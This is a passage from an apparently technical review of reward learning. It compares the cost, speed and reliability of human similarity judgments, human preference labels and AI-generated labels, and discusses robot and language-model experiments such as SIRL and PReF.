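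People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged responses again after three days and preferred the same one in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The nearest equivalent for similarity judgments is from the students who answered anchored triplets about landscape photographs on different days. Two of a student's answers to the same triplet agreed about 80% of the time. That suggests similarity judgments can be more stable, but the 68.0% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points because it is based on only 75 comparisons, and the two studies used very different material.

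We can also compare how often one person's answer matches the majority of other people's. The rate was 67.8% for THINGS, where guessing would give 33.3%, and 66.2% for the lawyers, where guessing would give 50%. The THINGS workers were therefore about 52% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement, and the lawyers about 32%. But the lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, which probably lowered their agreement. It's also easier to agree that a hammer doesn't belong with two desserts than to agree on the better of two competent legal memos.

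### What AI-generated labels buy

An AI-generated preference label costs about as much as one human similarity judgment about photographs. Banerjee and colleagues had a small language model write conversations with two candidate responses, then had a larger model judge each pair 32 times and took the majority vote. Writing and judging cost 1.0 cents per pair for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summaries. At those prices, $1,000 buys about 98,000 helpfulness labels from AI, or 769 from people at $1.30 each.

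They used both kinds of data to train three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and scored each trained model by how often another AI model preferred its responses to reference responses. With AI-labelled data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and then scores levelled off. With $1,000 of human data, the models' helpfulness hardly improved. With $13,000, two of the three were more helpful than they had ever been with AI-labelled data. On summaries, models trained on human data never did as well as those trained on AI-labelled data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best scores were 72% with AI-labelled data and 59% with human data. Splitting the budget between the two sources did no better than spending it all on the better one.

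This is good evidence that AI-labelled data is better value on a small budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The two kinds of data also contained different responses, which the models trained on directly, and an AI judge may favour writing like its own. If people could label short chats for 25 cents each, the 10,000 human labels that cost $13,000 in this comparison would cost about $2,500. AI labels would still be cheaper, but by a much smaller factor.

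The AI judge that produced the labels was very consistent. On average, 92% of its 32 votes on a helpfulness pair matched the majority. But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it always prefers the longer response. Banerjee and colleagues found that a different model, which they used to evaluate the results, agreed with people's choices 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as the two people agreed with each other. In GDPval, an automated grader agreed with professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the professionals agreed with one another.

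Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but with little bias, and AI-generated data as the reverse. As with artificial similarity judgments, collecting more AI labels won't remove the bias. He also notes that leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a series of reward models, reports that selecting training data fully automatically, without human annotation, did not give satisfactory results. Its developers couldn't afford to use the strongest models of the time at scale, so the result may not hold for current models.

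### Price, time and agreement compared

The costs "at current rates" in the table are based on $12 an hour plus Prolific's academic fee, and exclude discarded answers. Each similarity judgment is counted as four seconds, and preference labels use the measured time.

| Type of answer | Time | Price | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored triplet about drawings | 2.5 s (planned) | 0.7 cents paid | – |
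| Choice of the better of two drawings | – | 0.6 cents paid | – |
| Odd-one-out judgment about photographs | 2.8 s | 0.5 cents paid, 1.8 cents at current rates | 68% with the majority of others (guessing: 33%) |
| Preference label for a short chat | 57 s | 25 cents at current rates | 63% to 80% between two people, from other helpfulness studies (guessing: 50%) |
| Preference label for long answers | 7 min | $1.86 at current rates | – |
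| Lawyer's preference label | 1.9 min | $4 or $32 in estimated value | 66% with the majority of others (guessing: 50%) |
| Professional's comparison of long deliverables | Over 1 h | Over $125 at $125 an hour | 71% between two people |
| AI-generated preference label | – | 1 to 2 cents | 66% to 78% between a person and a similar AI judge |

A preference label for long answers costs about 100 times as much as an odd-one-out judgment about photographs, mostly because the answers take longer to read. An odd-one-out judgment about long answers would involve reading three of them, while a preference label involves two. If the time grew in proportion, the judgment would take over ten minutes and cost about $2.80, more than the preference label. Similarity judgments are cheap only for items that people can compare quickly, such as pictures, single words or short descriptions of actions.

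The total cost depends as much on the number of answers as on the price of each one. Jensen and colleagues collected three times as many answers for their map of the drawings as for their ranking by quality. But a map of familiar objects can stay useful for years, while labels comparing a particular model's outputs lose value when developers replace the model.

Developers who buy similarity judgments still have to buy some preference labels, so the choice also depends on how many labels the similarity map saves and how often they can reuse it.

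## Similarity judgments and preference labels compared on the same task

A similarity map can save preference labels only if similarity judgments reveal something that preference labels reveal slowly or not at all. To see what that might be, suppose that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … = w·φ(x)

Here φ(x) lists the features of a robot's movement x, such as the height of the mug above the table and its distance from the laptop, and w lists the weight that one person gives each feature.

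Similarity judgments depend on the features φ but contain no information about the reward weights w. With enough judgments, researchers can recover the features up to a rotation, shift and rescaling. The rotation is harmless because rotating the weights in the same way leaves every reward unchanged.

One owner of the coffee robot, Ana, wants her favourite mug kept low and has weights of (−1, 0). Another owner, Ben, wants the mug kept high above his steaming dinner and has weights of (1, 0).

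| Movement | Height | Distance from laptop | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both owners can share this map and give identical similarity judgments, even though, by the Bradley-Terry formula, Ana prefers A to B 88% of the time and Ben 12% of the time.

The owners' preference labels lack information about the laptop. Neither owner cares about it, so both are indifferent between A and C, and a reward model can fit their labels without representing distance from the laptop. When a third person asks the robot to avoid the laptop, the model has to learn that feature from scratch. The similarity map places A as far from C as from B, so it already captures the feature, provided that the people who judged the movements noticed it.

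Labels from many people with different priorities reveal more features, but not their scale. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write everyone's rewards as ΛᵀΦ, where Λ holds the weights and Φ the features. For any invertible matrix R,

ΛᵀΦ = (ΛᵀR⁻¹)(RΦ)

so preference labels can't distinguish the features Φ from the stretched or skewed version RΦ. With unlimited labels this wouldn't matter, because the rewards are the same. With few labels it does. A feature stretched tenfold needs only a tenth of the weight, so a learner that favours small weights will pick it up sooner.

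### The SIRL experiments

Bobu and colleagues compared the two kinds of data directly. Their method, Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL), trains a neural network on odd-one-out judgments about robot movements. If a person keeps P₁ and P₂ together and rejects N, the triplet loss is

max(0, d(P₁,P₂) − d(P₁,N) + α) + max(0, d(P₁,P₂) − d(P₂,N) + α)

where d is the squared distance between the network's outputs and α is a constant. This is the GNMDS loss applied to both inequalities in the judgment. With α = 1, suppose the three squared distances are d(P₁,P₂) = 1, d(P₁,N) = 4 and d(P₂,N) = 1.5. The first term is zero and the second is 0.5, so training pushes P₂ away from N and pulls it towards P₁. Since the network calculates a movement's coordinates from the movement itself, it can also place movements that nobody has judged. The researchers then freeze the network and train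 a reward model on top of it with preference labels.

The comparison used two simulated settings. In GridRobot, a robot crosses a five-by-five grid containing two obstacles and a laptop. The four features that matter are the distance to each of these three objects and the angle of the robot's hand. In JacoRobot, an arm with seven joints moves over a table near a laptop and a person. Its four features are the hand's height, whether it stays upright, and its distances from the laptop and the person. This setting is much harder because 2,037 numbers describe each movement, compared with 19 in GridRobot.

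Each network received between 100 and 1,000 training queries, answered by simulated people. SIRL's were similarity judgments. The alternatives were:

- networks trained on the same number of preference labels, from one simulated person who cared equally about all the features, or from 10 or 50 people with different rewards,
- an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct movements without any human answers,
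- a random network with no training.

Bobu and colleagues tested the networks on feature-prediction error and preference accuracy. To measure the error, they froze each network and checked how well a linear formula could recover the four true features from its output. To measure accuracy, they trained reward models for 20 new reward functions, on 10 to 190 preference labels each, and counted how often each model predicted further labels correctly.

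With 1,000 similarity queries, SIRL beat every alternative on both measures in both settings. With only 100 queries in JacoRobot, SIRL alone predicted preferences no better than chance, and SIRL initialized from the autoencoder only matched the autoencoder. Because the network is frozen, preference labels collected later can't correct a poor representation. SIRL began to pull ahead at 500 queries, so any saving comes only after collecting many similarity judgments.

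Surprisingly, the network pretrained on preferences often did worse than the random network, even though both could keep adjusting during the later training. Bobu and colleagues suggest this was because preference pretraining picked up features that only happened to go with the preferred movements. Including more people also involved a trade-off. Fifty people cover more kinds of preference than ten, but when they share 1,000 labels, each contributes only 20.

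The simulation favours SIRL in several respects. The simulated people judged similarity by exactly the four features that determined the later rewards, and they made no mistakes. Real people might attend to the speed of the arm or the shape of its path. The comparison also gave both methods the same number of queries, but a similarity judgment involves watching three movements and a preference label only two, so people could have given more preference labels in the same time.

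### Ten real users

Bobu and colleagues then recruited ten people on campus, most with a technical background, for a version of JacoRobot with only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person gave 100 similarity judgments, and all 1,000 went into one shared map. The researchers then assigned each person a scenario, for example that the robot should stay high above the table because there is smoke in the kitchen, and collected 100 preference labels. They used 70 of these for training and 30 for testing.

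The features were about twice as predictable from the SIRL network as from a random one. SIRL also predicted people's preferences better on average, but the advantage was much smaller than in the simulations. With ten people, it was also only moderately certain (p = 0.025). The advantage was slightly larger for the six people whose scenarios involved both features, which may mean the map had blended the two.

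The researchers rebuilt the map from nine people's similarity judgments and used it to learn the tenth person's preferences. Accuracy was almost the same as before and still better than with the random network (p = 0.043). A map can therefore help learn the preferences of someone whose similarity judgments weren't used to build it, at least when everyone has heard the same explanation of which two features matter.

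The main weakness is that the study compared SIRL only with a random network, not with a preference-trained one. It therefore shows that 1,000 similarity judgments are better than none, but not whether they are better than 1,000 more preference labels. The researchers chose the random network because it had been the best realistic alternative in the simulations. But the simulated similarity judgments were error-free, while the participants sometimes misjudged three-dimensional movements on a flat screen. If such mistakes hurt similarity judgments more than preference labels, the ranking of the two could change.

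Preference pretraining can also work much better than it did in these simulations. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) pretrained a reward model on preference data from ten earlier robot tasks, such as opening windows and drawers, so that a few adjustments would adapt it to any of them. On six new tasks, the robot then generally needed about a twentieth as many preference labels as an earlier method without pretraining. That method had used up to 50,000 labels for some tasks, so a twentieth can still be thousands. The researchers generated the pretraining labels from the earlier tasks' known reward functions. Where such tasks exist, preference pretraining is an alternative to similarity judgments that requires no human labels for the pretraining itself.

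### When similarity judgments pay for themselves

Suppose a map takes N similarity judgments at a cost of c_s each, and saves s preference labels at a cost of c_p each for every new user or task. With K users or tasks, the map pays for itself if

N · c_s < K · s · c_p

For example, 1,000 similarity judgments at 20 seconds each take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. If the map saves each user 50 preference labels at 15 seconds each, that is 750 seconds per user, so it takes 27 users to save more time than the judgments took. If the map saves only ten labels per user, it takes 134 users.

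At these speeds, the ten-person study could not have recovered the time spent on its 1,000 similarity judgments. Each person gave 70 labels for training, and even if the map had made all 70 unnecessary, the study would have needed at least 20 people to recover that time. This isn't a criticism of the study, which set out to test whether the map helps at all, but it shows how much reuse the method needs.

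The length of the items matters less than one might expect. If an odd-one-out judgment takes 1.5 times as long as a preference label, because it shows three items instead of two, the rule becomes

K > 1.5 · N / s

If building the map takes 1,000 judgments and saves each user 50 labels, the break-even point is 30 users, whether the items are photographs or long essays. Wages matter more than the type of item. If crowd workers paid $12 an hour build the map and it saves the time of specialists paid $125 an hour, the break-even point falls to three specialists, ignoring fees. This assumes the specialists see the items much as the crowd does.

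The hardest number to find is s, the difference between the labels needed with and without the map to reach the same accuracy. The method without the map should be the best other way of learning preferences. Choosing preference questions well already saves some labels, which leaves fewer for a similarity map to save. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so determining every weight is wasteful. Their method asks only questions that could change something the designer cares about, such as how the reward ranks movements in the setting where the robot will work. It was more efficient than the usual information-gain rule in robot simulations and in a language task.

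### Learning the map from preferences

Preference labels can also be used to estimate distances on a similarity map. The ideal point model assumes that each person has an ideal item and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Under this model, the answer to "Do you prefer the tiramisu or the steak?" shows which dish is closer to the person's ideal. The question is therefore an anchored triplet whose reference is an ideal dish that the researcher doesn't know.

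*Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020) fits one person's ideal point together with the way that person weighs differences between items. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, extend this to K people who have different ideal points but weigh differences in the same way. Each item has d known features, and a table M holds the shared weights. For a person with ideal point u, the difference between the squared distances to items x and y is

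xᵀMx − yᵀMy + (x − y)ᵀv, where v = −2Mu

This is a linear equation in the unknowns M and v. The symmetric table M contains d(d + 1)/2 unknown numbers and each person's v contains d, so even if every answer gave the exact difference, each person would have to supply at least

d + d(d + 1) / (2K)

answers on average. With ten features, one person working alone has to give 65. Among 55 people the number falls to 11 each, of which ten locate the person's own ideal point and one contributes to the shared weights. Real preference labels are noisy and show only which option won, so people have to give more of them, but the requirement grows in much the same way.

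Canal and colleagues also tested how well distances that match perception predict preferences. They used existing data in which 48 people had chosen the colour they preferred from each possible pair from a set of 37. Each colour had three coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look equally different. CIELAB distances predicted preferences markedly worse than distances learned from the preferences themselves. In the learned distances, lightness counted far more than hue.

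The similarity map had the right three axes, but their scale was wrong for preferences, so using such a map unchanged is risky. A reward model that can rescale the map, like the one trained on top of SIRL, can correct the error with enough labels, but the Gaussian process learner described at the start can't because it treats the similarities as fixed.

People who give few answers can't correct the scale. In *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove that if each item has d coordinates and each person compares at most d pairs, the answers generally reveal nothing about M, even with infinitely many people. Each new person adds d unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point, so for any wrong table M, one can choose ideal points that fit everyone's answers. If a network gives each image over a thousand coordinates, every user would have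 to answer more than a thousand questions.

Anchored triplets avoid the problem because the researcher knows the reference item, so people's answers can be pooled even if each person gives only a few. This is probably the best theoretical argument for similarity judgments, though it has exceptions. Wang and colleagues show that if the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways, as desserts might, researchers can learn the weights within each group from a few answers per person and then combine the results. Canal and colleagues need fewer answers per person if only a few combinations of features matter.

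### Learning the features from preferences

Shenfeld and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models, but also learn the features. Their method, PReF, trains a network to produce a handful of base rewards, then describes each user by a set of weights on those rewards. On one dataset, using more than six base rewards helped little. A new user answers 10 to 20 questions, which a program selects to reduce uncertainty about that user's weights. Random questions required over 40 answers to match the results from 15 answers to selected questions.

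In a test with 28 volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues used 15 answers from each person to personalise GPT-4o's replies. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply to the standard one 67% of the time (confidence interval 57% to 77%). If 15 such labels are enough, a similarity map can save at most a few of them, because it doesn't provide the weights. At the times used above, saving five labels per user would offset the time spent on 1,000 similarity judgments only after 267 users.

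But PReF has an initial cost too, because it needs many users to label the same pairs of replies. Few datasets include such labels, so the researchers mostly used language models to simulate the users. One of their datasets has 84 simulated users with 100 labels each. Collecting those 8,400 labels from people would cost about $2,100 at 25 cents per label, the earlier estimate for a short chat. A similarity map might be a cheaper way to obtain the features, but the researchers did not test one.

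Other work supports learning features from a varied group. Barreto, Dumoulin and Mao (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, also learn shared features and weight them for each person. The benefit over a single reward model grew with the number of people and with how much they disagreed, as the identifiability argument would suggest. *PAL* (2024) instead applies the ideal point model to language and image generators, scoring an output by its distance from a person's ideal. It did much worse than PReF in Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, but they developed PReF and compared the two on only one dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this type for treating each user's estimated weights as certain, which is risky after only a few answers.

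### Asking about features directly

When people can name the features that matter, asking about them may be simpler than inferring them from similarity. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people choose the better of two mushrooms, say which had the better colour, shape and so on, and describe what mattered. The program treated any feature a person left out as irrelevant. If someone chose a mushroom for its colour and didn't mention three other features, the program could swap those features between the two mushrooms to make up to seven new pairs with the same label.

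In simulations, this method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than plain preference labels did, especially when only one of the six features mattered. Results from 36 online participants, 12 for each type of question, followed the same pattern. People who answered the feature questions without writing descriptions took significantly longer than those who gave plain labels and found the task harder. Those who also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer than the plain-label group, even though they had more to do. With only 12 people per group, it would be unwise to conclude that writing descriptions takes no extra time.

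The participants were also following rewards the researchers had given them, in a world with a fixed list of six features. Similarity judgments are meant for cases where nobody has such a list. For the coffee robot, Peng and colleagues' questions would work well for height and distance from the laptop, but less well for whatever makes a movement look clumsy.

### Similarity and moral values

Wynn and colleagues tested whether human-like similarity judgments help a system learn values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to each other. They then took similarities for the same actions from a range of language models and gave each set of similarities to a simple learner. For 1,000 steps, the learner chose among 25 of the actions and received their morality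 scores. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

Learners chose more moral actions among the 25 unfamiliar ones when their model's similarities were closer to people's (a rank correlation of 0.63). The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers counted only similarities between familiar and unfamiliar actions, as their theory predicts. Every model also performed better when the researchers gradually blended human similarities into its own, which makes it less likely that models with more human-like similarities did well just because they were better models in general.

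The evidence that human-like similarities make the learning itself safer is weaker. Wynn and colleagues conclude that they do, and for most of the ten values they tested, learners with more human-like similarities took fewer bad actions while learning. For morality, however, these learners took slightly more immoral actions during the 1,000 learning steps (a correlation of 0.14) and took fewer only afterwards (−0.69). Human-like similarities also did not help learners generalise about how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. When the reward was the number of characters in the description, human similarities were not the best choice, as one would hope.

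The experiment gives no economic reason to collect similarity judgments. Fifty actions form 1,225 pairs, while rating the morality of all 50 directly takes only 50 answers per rater. Similarity judgments become worthwhile only if they can be reused for many users or many values, or if a model can extend them to actions that nobody has rated.

### Tests with language models

Wynn and colleagues had nine large language models choose actions directly. Most took fewer than one immoral action on average, which left little room for improvement, and the correlation between human-like similarities and reward fell to 0.1. Developers had already trained these models extensively on human preferences.

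Similarity in wording is also a poor guide to how a language model generalises. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models on one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values. The similarity of two values' descriptions in a standard text embedding barely predicted whether training on one would promote the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activations as it applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, where the best possible score was 0.89. The study did not test human similarity judgments, which might predict better than a text embedding. But the result suggests that a map of value names would be of little use unless training on it changed how the model represents behaviour.

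*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) gives a more direct example of how similarity in meaning differs from similarity in preference. Two comments about a new tax can use almost the same words but take opposite sides. An embedding based on meaning places them close together, while one based on opinion should not. On triplets chosen to be hard in this way, a standard text embedding was right 48.3% of the time, about as often as guessing. Training it for preferences raised that to 80.0%. On ordinary triplets, average accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 68.6%. Human similarity judgments could have the same problem if people compared the comments by topic, so the question would have to ask about the position each comment takes.

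*Cat, Rat, Meow* proposes, as future work, using human triplets about words to shape a language model's representations. None of these studies compares the results of giving language models similarity judgments with those of giving them preference labels that cost the same.

### Do pretrained models already supply the features?

The SIRL experiments started from raw joint positions, and with that input a random network was hard to beat. For text and images, developers can start from a network that already represents thousands of features. PReF's success with about 15 answers per user relied on such a network, and most of AligNet's gains in learning from single examples did not depend on human answers. In these domains, similarity judgments are unlikely to teach a model a feature it lacks.

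Similarity judgments may still correct how much each feature counts, as AligNet's linear transformation did. A crowd can supply these data even if each person answers only a few questions. But the colour study suggests that the weights that best match perception may not best predict preferences, in which case some of the correction would have to be undone.

For text and images, the saving s in the break-even rule should include only the labels that a map saves beyond those a pretrained network already saves. A fair test would start two versions from the same pretrained network, spend the same number of hours on similarity judgments for one and on preference labels from a varied group for the other, and compare how many labels each new user then has to give. A large saving is more likely for robots, sensors and other unusual data, as long as no suitable pretrained network exists for them.
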